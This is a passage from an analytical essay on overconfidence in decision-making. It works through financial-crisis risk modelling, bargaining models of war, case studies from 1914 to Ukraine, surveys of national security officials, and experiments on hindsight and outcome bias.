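A modeller who puts the chance of failure in a slump at 20% when it is 40% therefore understates the danger to the top slice by a factor of about 160. Records of how often slices failed in normal times would barely help the modeller choose between the two figures, and the country had not had a national housing slump for decades.

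A modeller who has no idea which of the last three rows is right should not just pick the 20% row. If each row gets equal weight, the chance of loss is about 2.4%, far too high for a security that investors treat as almost perfectly safe. Choosing one convenient figure and then forgetting how uncertain it was is a form of overprecision, although a modeller paid to get the security a high rating might do it knowingly.

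### What standard methods showed in 2005

Löffler (2008) argues in *Caught in the Housing Crash* that banks cannot blame the crisis on a lack of suitable models. Using house prices up to June 2005, he simulated 100,000 possible futures with a simple textbook method, in which each quarter's price change depends on the previous quarter's change plus a random shock.

His results depended heavily on which price index he used. With one that started in 1987, even the worst 0.1% of possible futures involved little more than a pause in price growth. With an inflation-adjusted index that started in 1975, prices in late 2008 were at least 2% lower than they actually were in the worst 1% of possible futures. Banks typically aim to survive anything short of a one-in-1,000 year, so by their own standards they should have prepared for a fall as large as the one that happened.

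Löffler argues that a careful risk manager would have distrusted the shorter index, because a standard test could not rule out that prices would grow ever faster. He reached the same conclusion with many other versions of the method. However, he already knew about the crash when he chose between the indexes, and prices kept falling after his data ended. His results show that ordinary methods could have given a warning, though they would not have predicted the full crash.

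Fannie Mae, the large government-sponsored mortgage company, planned for much less. In its stress test, house prices fell by 5% at once and then returned to their usual growth. Löffler calculates that three years on, this scenario was milder than the worst 3% of his simulations, although the company said it wanted to withstand far rarer events.

He concludes that either risk managers didn't use their tools properly or their superiors ignored the results. Lehman's analysts had gone further than his model, estimating a 5% chance of a fall close to the one that happened. If Lehman's chiefs knew of that forecast, their lack of preparation looks more like a gamble than a failure to imagine the crash. If nobody told them, poor communication was part of the problem, as it was at NASA before the Challenger launch.

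### The official inquiry and its dissents

In 2009 Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, with six members chosen by Democrats and four by Republicans. It reported in January 2011 and split along party lines.

The six Democratic appointees to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable. They blamed weak regulation, excessive borrowing, poor risk management at large firms, and a breakdown in ethics. They thought bankers and officials had ignored warnings, and that firms had trusted mathematical models instead of using judgement. They also criticized pay that rewarded short-term gains. Overconfidence is therefore part of their account, but they did not separate its effects from those of greed, bad incentives or dishonesty.

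Peter Wallison, a Republican appointee, dissented alone. He argued that there would have been no crisis without government housing policy, which he blamed for 27 million subprime and other risky loans. The majority thought Fannie Mae and its sister company, Freddie Mac, had contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause.

The other three Republicans, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, rejected both accounts. They pointed out that several European countries had also suffered housing bubbles and bank failures, despite different regulations and housing policies. They listed ten causes that had combined to produce the crisis. One was that large financial firms had taken on huge housing risks that were likely to go wrong at the same time. They wrote that some managers had knowingly bet on rising house prices, while others had not considered the danger carefully enough.

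## Evidence from many wars, crises and officials

Economists studying the financial crisis could compare banks run by overconfident chief executives with other banks. Major wars are rarer than bank failures, and leaders' beliefs about them are harder to measure, so political scientists have relied partly on theory to work out what effects overconfidence could have.

They start from the premise that war wastes lives and money. If two governments knew how a war between them would end, both would be better off agreeing on that result without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that most explanations of war do not show why the two sides fail to make such a deal.

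### Why two governments might find no deal

In a simple example, two countries both want a prize worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and each side expects the fighting to cost it 10. The first country puts its chance of winning at 70%, so it values war at 70 − 10 = 60 and will not settle for less. The second puts its chance at 60%, so it will not settle for less than 50. Together they demand 110, so no division of the prize can satisfy both.

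If they put their chances at 55% and 45% instead, they demand only 45 and 35. Any deal that gives the first country between 45 and 65 is then better for both than war.

Political scientists call the first situation mutual optimism, because the two estimates add up to more than 100%. Mutual optimism does not always rule out a deal, since the cost of war matters too:

| Estimated chances of winning | Cost of war to each side | Least that each will accept | Does a deal exist? |
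|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 10 | 60 and 50 | No |
| 55% and 45% | 10 | 45 and 35 | Yes |
| 60% and 55% | 10 | 50 and 45 | Yes |
| 60% and 55% | 5 | 55 and 50 | No |
| 100% and 100% | 55 | 45 and 45 | Yes |

The third and fourth rows show how a short-war illusion could matter. In this model, two governments that agree about the odds can always find a deal, however low they expect the costs of war to be, as long as there are some. But if they are also somewhat too hopeful about winning, underestimating those costs can leave no deal that both would accept.

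Fearon points out that two governments can disagree about their chances in a war without either being overconfident. Each knows things about its own troops, plans and allies that the other does not, so both may reasonably rate their own chances highly. Leaders may also disagree because they believe their own nationalist rhetoric, or because war is so complicated that analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts. Fearon does not consider either of these two reasons fully rational.

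Secrets alone do not explain war either, because both sides would gain by revealing what they knew and making a deal. Fearon argues that governments have good reasons to lie. A weak government can claim to be strong in the hope of better terms, so its enemy has little reason to believe such claims even when they are true. A strong government may hide its advantages so that the enemy cannot prepare for them. In July 1914 the Germans heard that Russia would fight for Serbia, but their foreign secretary had already dismissed such talk as "some blustering".

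Fearon's example of a disagreement about military strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese gave themselves even odds, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to nearly 150%. In RSIS's *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), however, Dominic Johnson calls the war a striking case of Russian overconfidence. He notes that Japan had the better navy and outnumbered the Russians on land by three to one, because most of Russia's army was in Europe. Japanese secrecy may excuse the Russians for underrating Japan, but not for being nearly certain of beating an enemy whose plans they did not know, which was overprecision.

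A declining power may also start a war even when both sides agree about the odds, because nobody can hold the rising power to a promise not to exploit its future strength. The German generals who feared Russia's growth in 1914 faced this problem and could have chosen war for that reason, without any mutual optimism.

### Can rational governments fight because both expect to win?

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) set out to prove that secrets cannot lead two rational governments to fight merely by making both optimistic. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and both pay a small fee. If either refuses, neither gains or loses anything.

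1. Alice might decide to play if she rolls 4, 5 or 6, since these numbers beat a random roll more often than they lose to one.
2. Bob can reason in the same way, so he will agree only if he also has at least a 4. If Alice has a 4, the best she can hope for is a tie, and she should refuse.
3. Bob should refuse with a 4 too. Now each of them plays only with a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie, and both should refuse with a 5.
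4. Only the 6s are left. Two 6s always tie, and the players would still have to pay the fee, so nobody plays.

An enemy's willingness to fight is a sign of its strength. A government that understands this should lower its estimate of its own chances of winning, and Fey and Ramsay show that a deal then becomes possible. The result holds even if leaders ignore some kinds of unwelcome news. It can fail if the two sides disagree for reasons other than having different information, for instance if each has always assumed that its soldiers are braver.

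If Fey and Ramsay are right, a war caused by mutual optimism is evidence that somebody reasoned badly. Slantchev and Tarar disagree in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). They object that Fey and Ramsay's model lets either side impose peace, even on an enemy that would rather fight. In their own, more standard model, one government makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war.

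To put numbers on it, let the prize again be worth 100 and the war cost each side 10. A challenger demands a share. If it is strong it has a 70% chance of winning a war and will accept no less than 60. If it is weak it has a 30% chance and will accept 20. The defender does not know which it faces, but correctly thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the challenger is strong. It can make one of two sensible offers:

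- An offer of 60 guarantees peace and leaves the defender with 40.
- An offer of 20 leaves the defender with 80 if the challenger is weak. If the challenger is strong, there is a war that is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to the defender. On average the defender gets ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 20 = 60.

The defender makes the low offer, which leads to war one time in three. In those cases, the defender estimates its chance of winning at about 57% and the challenger estimates its own at 70%. The two estimates add up to 127% even though neither government is overconfident.

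Fey and Ramsay had already criticised models of this kind. Once the challenger refuses the defender's offer, the defender knows that it faces a strong enemy and is no longer optimistic when the fighting begins. It would like to make a better offer, and they think war breaks out in the model only because the rules forbid a second one.

They have a point, since real governments can often keep talking. But most of the wars blamed on overconfidence began when one side attacked, and the other could not simply choose peace. Stalin, for example, could not have imposed peace on Hitler in June 1941. An earlier version of the reply, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, accepts that Fey and Ramsay's proof is mathematically correct but argues that it reveals little about real crises.

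The two sides partly agree. In a companion paper, Fey and Ramsay show that if either government can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. In another, they find that wars can start even when both sides are pessimistic. So a historian who discovers that two governments' estimates of their chances of winning added up to more than 100% has not yet shown that either was overconfident, or that their disagreement caused the war.

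### False optimism before every major war

Theory can show only what is possible, but Van Evera's *Causes of War* examines what governments actually believed. He lists false optimism as one of five conditions that make war more likely, and considers it the only one that is still common. After surveying thirty wars, he concluded that since 1740 no major war had begun without some false optimism about which side was stronger.

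Most wars easily fit this claim, because most have a loser, and the loser usually hoped for a better result. Even Japan in 1941 fits, because its leaders counted on a German victory, although many of them doubted that they could defeat the United States. An idea like this can be "a description masquerading as an explanation", a phrase the Hoover Institution quotes in discussing the historian Geoffrey Blainey. Blainey had argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength.

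Some false optimism would precede wars even if leaders were not generally too optimistic. Imagine many disputes over a prize worth 100, in which each side has a 50% chance of winning and war costs each side 10. Each government's analysts are equally likely to estimate its chance at 65% or 35%, so their errors average out to zero. A deal is impossible only when both estimates are 65%, which happens in a quarter of the disputes. If those disputes end in war and the rest in peace, both sides will have been too optimistic before every war.

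Now suppose all the analysts add 15 percentage points to their estimates, which become 80% and 50%. A deal is impossible unless both governments hear the lower figure, so three-quarters of the disputes end in war. Overconfidence has tripled the number of wars. But Van Evera's claim would be true in both cases, so we cannot tell from it how much of the false optimism before real wars came from overconfidence and how much from ordinary error.

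To find out, we would also need to know what governments believed in disputes that ended peacefully. Van Evera knew of the rule that theories of war need testing on cases of peace, but wrote that he had never found it useful. His survey also depends on working out, long after the event, what governments had believed. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* notes that researchers often infer after a war that governments had been optimistic, and are sometimes wrong.

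### Two wars and two crises

Johnson's *Overconfidence and War* (2004) compared 1914 and Vietnam with two crises that ended without war. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia instead of fighting him. In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove them.

According to Palaima's review, Johnson expected overconfident leaders to overestimate their own side, underestimate the enemy and neglect intelligence. He also expected the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning to add up to more than 100%. Johnson concluded that positive illusions had strongly influenced the two decisions for war, and that leaders had kept such illusions in check in the two peaceful crises. He thinks open debate and constitutional limits on leaders do the most to restrain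 these illusions.

The comparison is a better test than a list of wars, but it covers only four cases. If positive illusions had nothing to do with war, the two cases that showed the most of them would still be the two wars one time in six. Johnson also knew how each crisis had ended when he judged what the leaders believed.

Palaima mostly liked the book but noted that the Munich agreement averted war "at least temporarily", since Germany invaded Poland eleven months later. He also wrote that after Johnson had considered rival explanations such as groupthink and domestic politics, there was "still room for" positive illusions, which is a much weaker conclusion than saying they caused the wars.

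Munich is also a problematic case because British leaders in 1938 greatly overestimated the damage that German bombers could do to London. They may have kept the peace because they were too pessimistic, not because they judged the odds well. In *What Were They Thinking?*, his lecture notes on misperception, Van Evera accepts that mistaken beliefs sometimes prevent wars, but he thinks they more often raise the risk of war.

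The Cuban missile crisis is a more useful comparison because Kennedy had approved the Bay of Pigs landing only eighteen months earlier. He and many of the same advisers were more cautious in 1962, but they also risked nuclear war, which would have been far worse than a failed landing by exiles. The last row of the earlier table shows that two governments can both be certain of winning and still prefer a deal if the war would be destructive enough. So fear of nuclear war could explain the peaceful outcome even if Kennedy's confidence had not changed.

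Vietnam may not fit Johnson's theory. Gelb and Betts found that American presidents were deeply pessimistic when they escalated the war. If they are right, only one of Johnson's two wars clearly fits.

Johnson also suggests that natural selection favoured overconfidence because it helped people fight harder and bluff opponents. In *Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011), he and two colleagues used a computer simulation of competing states to argue that overconfidence can help in war. If so, overconfidence should precede some victories as well as defeats, and people who write about disasters will tend to overlook those victories.

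### A war game and a survey of officials

In an experiment, researchers can record how confident people are before anyone knows the result. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Johnson and colleagues asked volunteers to play the leaders of imaginary countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before the game, they predicted how well they would do compared with everyone else. On average the players overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

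The researchers also measured testosterone. Players with more of it had higher expectations, but the link disappeared when the researchers analyzed men and women separately. The link might therefore come from other differences between men and women, not from testosterone itself.

The war game let researchers compare players' forecasts with their later decisions to attack, a comparison historians can rarely make. But the researchers did not randomly assign confidence, so competitive people might both rate themselves highly and attack more often, without the first causing the second. The players also risked very little by starting a war.

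Professionals were also overconfident in the survey of national security officials mentioned earlier. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman ran the survey between 2015 and 2023 with 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries. They were at four colleges for people in mid-career or above, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A small share of the questions asked for forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

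*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman's account of the results, compares the officials with people recruited online to take the same survey as one class at the National War College, and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study.

| Stated chance that a claim was true | How often it was true: officials | Online participants | Good Judgment Project volunteers |
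|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials did about as badly as the online participants. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) found overconfidence among soldiers and civilians, men and women, and Americans and foreigners. The Good Judgment Project volunteers did much better, but they answered different questions, which may have been easier.

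Even when the officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They had some knowledge, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But they were so overprecise that 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

Friedman also tested whether the wording of a question affected the answers. He asked half of a group how likely it was that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100% at most. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the totals averaged 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false.

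This suggests how mutual optimism could arise without vanity. If planners in one country ask whether their attack will succeed, and planners in the other ask whether their defence will hold, both may overestimate their chances. However, an excess of 10 percentage points would not often prevent a deal by itself. In the bargaining example, the two sides could still reach a deal if each expected the war to cost at least 5, a twentieth of the prize's value.

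The survey measured the officials' quick reactions, mostly to factual questions, and did not test whether they overestimated their own country's power. The same article describes mixed results from studies of analysts' professional forecasts. Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident in 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East, while American estimates of which countries would build nuclear weapons were overconfident at first and later improved. Careful work can evidently reduce the bias, though the leaders who decide on war may rely on intuition.

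Friedman found that a little training helped too. Officials who spent about two minutes before the survey reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups gave less extreme answers and scored better than those who had not, although on average they still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Each official took the survey only once, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

A bias that nearly all officials share cannot explain why only some disputes lead to war. It could still make wars more common, as it did in the imaginary world where every analyst added 15 points.

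### Does confidence come before the decision to fight or after it?

Leaders may also become more confident once they have decided to fight. In *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney argue that people weigh their options fairly evenly while they are choosing, but that once they have made up their minds, or think war is unavoidable, they concentrate on carrying out the plan and become overconfident about it. The theory is named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, knowing that he was starting a civil war.

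Something similar happens with much smaller decisions. In a study published in 1968, the psychologists Knox and Inkster asked people at a Canadian racetrack how likely their horse was to win. People who had just placed a bet were more confident than people about to place one. The first group had no better information about the horses, but they had committed themselves.

If the theory is right, confidence on the eve of a war may result from the decision to fight, so it matters whether a forecast came before or after that decision. Central Command's optimistic forecast for the occupation of Iraq apparently came after the decision to confront Saddam. The German army's forecasts for its Soviet campaign likewise narrowed between August and December 1940, as the plan to invade became firmer. But McNamara became less hopeful in the months after Johnson approved the ground war in Vietnam.

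The theory could also explain Johnson's four cases differently. The leaders of 1914 and the Americans in Vietnam chose to fight, while the British in 1938 and Kennedy in 1962 did not. If choosing war makes people more confident, we would expect more overconfidence in the two wars even if it had not caused either of them.

Confidence that arises only after a government has decided to fight cannot explain that decision, but it may still lead the government to reject a last offer of peace or to send too few troops.

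### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and tried to seize Kyiv. By early April its troops had withdrawn from the area, but the war continued. In his 2023 essay for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Johnson presents the invasion as another case of overconfidence. He argues that Russia overestimated its army, its supplies and its control over events, and underestimated Ukrainian resistance and the help Ukraine would get from other countries.

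Johnson adds that states tend to exaggerate the threats they face. He argues that Russian leaders overrated both the danger to their country and their ability to remove it by force. This might also explain how fear and optimism could coexist in 1914. But including both errors makes the theory hard to refute, since most governments that attack can point to some threat and hope to succeed. Johnson applied the theory to Ukraine after he knew how the invasion had gone, so the case does not test whether it can predict wars.

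The attempt on Kyiv suggests that Russian leaders expected to win quickly, but without their private papers we cannot tell how sure they were, and they may have known that they were gambling. Johnson notes that many outside observers also expected a quick Russian victory. Weeks before the invasion, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

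As with the Soviet Union in 1941, the outsiders' agreement makes the attacker's forecast look more reasonable. Motivated belief does not easily explain the outsiders' mistake, and they may have shared the Russians' poor information about how well each side would fight. But Russia had more reason to plan for a longer war, because it was risking its army and the outsiders risked very little by being wrong.

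## How overconfidence gets the blame, and where the reasoning can fail

In 2002, General Franks told President Bush that the United States could "absolutely" defeat Iraq. A few months later, Paul Wolfowitz was just as confident when he dismissed General Shinseki's estimate of the troops needed after Iraq's defeat. Anyone who blames the war on overconfidence will quote Wolfowitz but not Franks, because Franks's prediction came true when the Iraqi army collapsed within three weeks.

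Writers often blame a disaster on overconfidence because they find a confident statement that preceded it. This method picks out the confident statements that proved wrong and ignores the rest. It also doesn't establish whether the speaker believed the statement, whether the evidence supported it, or whether more doubt would have changed the decision.

### Tuchman's test for folly

Few writers say what would count as evidence for such a verdict, but Tuchman (2014), in *The march of folly*, did. The book, which first appeared in 1984, defines folly as a government's pursuit of a policy that harms the country's own interests. She set three criteria:

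1. People at the time saw that the policy was harmful.
2. The government had a feasible alternative.
3. The policy was that of a group, not a single ruler, and lasted beyond any one political lifetime.

The first criterion is meant to avoid hindsight by having historians look for warnings from the time. But most large decisions have critics, including decisions that turn out well, so a useful test would also include the quality of the critics' arguments. George Ball was right to warn against a ground war in Vietnam, but the war with China that he also feared never happened.

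A 1984 review in The New York Review of Books pointed out that one could make much the same case against the American revolutionaries if they had lost. They were free and prosperous, and they fought the most powerful country in the world over a constitutional principle. John Dickinson, who refused to sign the Declaration of Independence, had warned them of the danger. The reviewer concluded that such people seem to look determined or foolish depending on how events turn out.

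The reviewer also complained that Tuchman criticized British ministers of the period for lacking self-confidence when they were weak and for arrogance when they were strong. No behaviour could count against an explanation applied this way. Kirkus Reviews similarly thought that tracing one idea through a set of examples in *The March of Folly* played to her weaknesses.

Showing that a decision was folly does not show that the leaders were overconfident, because none of Tuchman's three criteria for folly concerns what leaders expected. She counted the attack on Pearl Harbor as folly, but many Japanese leaders doubted that they could win.

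Tuchman's idea of "wooden-headedness" comes closer to overconfidence. She meant judging a situation by fixed ideas, ignoring signs that they are wrong and "acting according to wish". Her main example is Plan 17, the French war plan of 1914, which concentrated on an advance towards the Rhine and barely guarded the French army's left flank. The plan made sense only if the Germans kept their reserve troops out of the front line and so had too few men to come through western Belgium. From 1913 the French staff received evidence that the Germans would use those reserves, and ignored it. If Tuchman is right, this was overprecision. But Morgan-Owen thinks Joffre, the French commander, expected less from his attack than she assumes.

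### Hindsight bias

Tuchman tried to guard against hindsight, but experiments suggest that trying is not enough. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, the psychologist Fischhoff (2003) asked students in Israel to read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He did not tell some students how the event ended. He told each of the other groups that a different one of four possible outcomes had happened. All the students then judged how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

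| Outcome | Average estimate by students who did not know the outcome | Average estimate by students told that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff tested four events, two of them on two groups of students each, which allowed 24 comparisons. Hearing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

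Some of this increase could be sensible, since someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about how well they fought. So Fischhoff told 80 other students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked another group to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome, the error was 8.7 points. This last task is close to what a historian does when judging what a leader should have expected.

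The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. A historian of a disaster may likewise give too much weight to the warnings that came true. Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced this research. He credits her with showing how hindsight led people to blame Admiral Kimmel and President Roosevelt for missing warning signs hidden among irrelevant information.

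Later studies have found a smaller effect, and some have found none. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

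Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful attempt with 890 people and an effect of 0.60, and two failures, which may be the same study. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12. Rubin quotes Blank and colleagues, who concluded in 2026 that researchers had probably overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

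Hindsight bias can make a well-calibrated leader look overconfident. Suppose a leader correctly estimates before a war that it has a 30% chance of failure. If the war fails and hindsight adds 10.8 points to a historian's estimate, the historian will put that chance at about 41% and judge the leader overconfident by about 11 points. But an error of this size cannot explain the largest gaps, such as the thousandfold difference between NASA managers' and engineers' estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle. Both groups made their estimates without knowing the shuttle's final record.

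Fischhoff reports in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better.

### Outcome bias

People also judge decisions by their results even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 American students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

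The students might have suspected that the doctor knew more than they did, so Baron and Hershey also tested simple gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300 on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, they rated his decision higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

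Most people seem to know they should not judge this way. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the medical experiment whether the outcome should count, and seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated that experiment with 692 people and found a large effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. The evidence for outcome bias is therefore more consistent than the evidence for hindsight bias.

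Outcome bias can make a reasonable gamble look reckless, and a critic may then blame overconfidence. However, Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision when we don't know what the decision makers knew. They add that governments rarely appoint commissions to investigate policies that turn out well. As a result, the best-documented decisions are mostly failures.

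### Why studying only disasters misleads

Suppose researchers examine 100 disasters and find that the leaders were overconfident in 80 of them. To tell whether overconfidence made disaster more likely, they would also need to know how common it was among leaders whose decisions turned out well. Each row of the table shows a different possible rate among those leaders, assuming 400 successes.

| Overconfident leaders in 100 disasters | Overconfident leaders in 400 successes | Share of overconfident leaders' decisions that ended in disaster | Share of other leaders' decisions that ended in disaster |
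|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 320 (80%) | 20% | 20% |
| 80 | 200 (50%) | 29% | 9% |
| 80 | 360 (90%) | 18% | 33% |

In the top row, overconfidence is unrelated to disaster. In the middle row, overconfident leaders have about three times as many disasters as the others, and in the bottom row they have fewer. Researchers who study only disasters see the same 80% in all three rows. The Challenger graph has the same flaw because it included only the flights with damaged O-rings.

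Even the pattern in the middle row would not prove that overconfidence caused the disasters. For example, overconfident leaders might take on harder tasks. But a researcher who finds the pattern in the top row has good reason to look for another cause.

### How overconfidence can pay

The bottom row may seem far-fetched, but Johnson and Fowler built a mathematical model in which overconfidence brings an advantage. It works as follows:

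1. Two rivals want a prize worth r. One of them is stronger and would win a fight.
2. Each misjudges the other's strength. In the simple version, the error is always the same size and is equally likely to be too high or too low. Overconfident rivals also overrate their own strength by a fixed amount.
3. Each rival claims the prize if they think they are the stronger.
4. If only one claims the prize, that rival gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger takes the prize. If neither claims it, nobody gets anything.
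5. Rivals with more successful levels of confidence have more offspring or imitators, so those levels spread.

A rival's average payoff is W(r − c) − Lc + Or, where W is the chance of fighting and winning, L the chance of fighting and losing, and O the chance of getting the prize unopposed.

Overconfidence can raise this payoff. Suppose the error in judging the other's strength is always 2 points. The table compares a rival who judges their own strength correctly with one who overrates it by 2 points.

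| Rival's true position | Claims if accurate about own strength | Claims if overconfident | Effect of overconfidence on average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points stronger | Always | Always | None |
| 1 point stronger | Half the time | Always | Gains r/2 − c/4 |
| 1 point weaker | Half the time | Half the time | None |
| 3 points weaker | Never | Half the time, and loses | Loses c/2 |

A rival who is 1 point stronger and judges their own strength accurately still gives up half the time, because they overrate the opponent. Overconfidence cancels that mistake, but it also leads much weaker rivals into fights they lose. If the prize is worth 100 and the harm from fighting is 40, the slightly stronger rival gains 40 from overconfidence and the much weaker one loses 20. If all four positions are equally common, overconfidence is beneficial on average whenever the prize is worth more than 1.5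 times the harm from fighting.

Johnson and Fowler prove that when this ratio is above 3/2, the simple version has only one stable result, in which everyone is overconfident. Between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident and underconfident people can coexist, and a population of accurate people is also possible if the errors are small. Below 1/3, underconfidence can take over.

In a more realistic version of the model, the errors vary in size and follow a bell curve. Overconfidence then wins out when the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of a fight. It can spread even when the cost exceeds the prize, because rivals often give way without fighting. Larger errors favour larger biases, so Johnson and Fowler expect the most extreme overconfidence in unfamiliar situations, such as dealings with foreign countries or new technology.

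If the model is right, overconfidence may have contributed to many successes. In the example, half of the extra claims caused by overconfidence win a prize and the rest end in defeat, but a historian who studied only defeats would miss the successful claims. Johnson and Fowler remark that people may notice overconfidence only when it ends badly, even where it is beneficial overall. *Fortune Favours the Bold* found a similar advantage in simulated wars. Overconfident states attempted more conquests, joined attacks on weak states more often and fought wars that cautious states wrongly avoided.

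However, the people in Johnson and Fowler's model claim the prize whenever they think they would win, whatever its size. Someone who judged their chances accurately and took the stakes into account could claim more boldly when the prize was large, and would do just as well without false beliefs. Johnson and Fowler present overconfidence as a useful shortcut for creatures that cannot easily do this calculation, so a government with a planning staff should need it less.

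The beliefs that spread in the model may also not be the ones that are best for everyone. In the example, each person gains an average of 38.75 per contest if everyone is accurate, but only 30 if everyone is overconfident. The share of contests that end in fights rises from one in eight to one in two. Johnson and Fowler themselves suggest that a bias that helped our ancestors may do harm now that fighting brings greater losses.

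The model concerns people who overrate their strength compared with a rival's. It does not cover overprecision, which was the clearer error in the German forecasts of 1941 and the American estimate of Iraq's weapons.

### Memoirs, inquiries and boasts

Comparing successes with disasters would help only if historians could tell who was overconfident, but much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. *Revisiting the study of policy failures* describes judgements of policy as "framing contests" that pit a policy's makers and supporters against its critics and victims.

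In disputes over blame, people may admit to overconfidence or deny it, depending on the accusation. Someone accused of recklessness will want to claim they had doubts, as General Halder did when he said in November 1941 that the army had known its limits from the start. People accused of lying may prefer to say they were sincerely mistaken, so a banker facing a fraud investigation has good reason to say that nobody saw the crash coming. Subordinates can also blame a superior's arrogance, as German generals blamed Hitler's.

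Witnesses can pass these biases on to official inquiries. The first international report on Chernobyl, which relied on Soviet experts, blamed the operators for much that later turned out to be the designers' fault.

Honest witnesses may be unreliable too. In early 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's coming trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened, and lower for events they thought had not. A minister who sincerely remembers foreseeing a disaster may be making the same mistake.

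Public boasts can mislead in the opposite direction, by making doubters look confident. Suppose 90% of confident leaders promise victory in public, but so do 80% of leaders with serious doubts. A historian who starts with a 50% probability that a leader was confident should raise it to only 53% after reading such a promise. Private diaries are more informative. If 60% of confident leaders and 10% of doubtful ones write in their diaries that victory is certain, reading such an entry should raise the probability from 50% to 86%.

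Dean Acheson's public statements about Indochina differed greatly from his private ones. But officials can also exaggerate their doubts in private papers, especially when they are arguing for a new plan.

### When incentives produce the belief

Sincere overconfidence raises a harder problem, since people may believe something partly because it is profitable or comforting. Tuchman's wooden-headed rulers, who act "according to wish", seem to have such motivated beliefs. So do the German officers of 1914, if Förster is right that they needed to believe in a quick victory to justify their place in society.

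A belief that someone holds because it benefits them can still pass most tests of sincerity. A banker whose bonus depends on rising house prices may come to believe, for that reason, that they will rise. He will then say so in private, write it in his diary and perhaps buy a second house. This evidence correctly shows that he was overconfident, but it does not rule out greed as the cause of his overconfidence.

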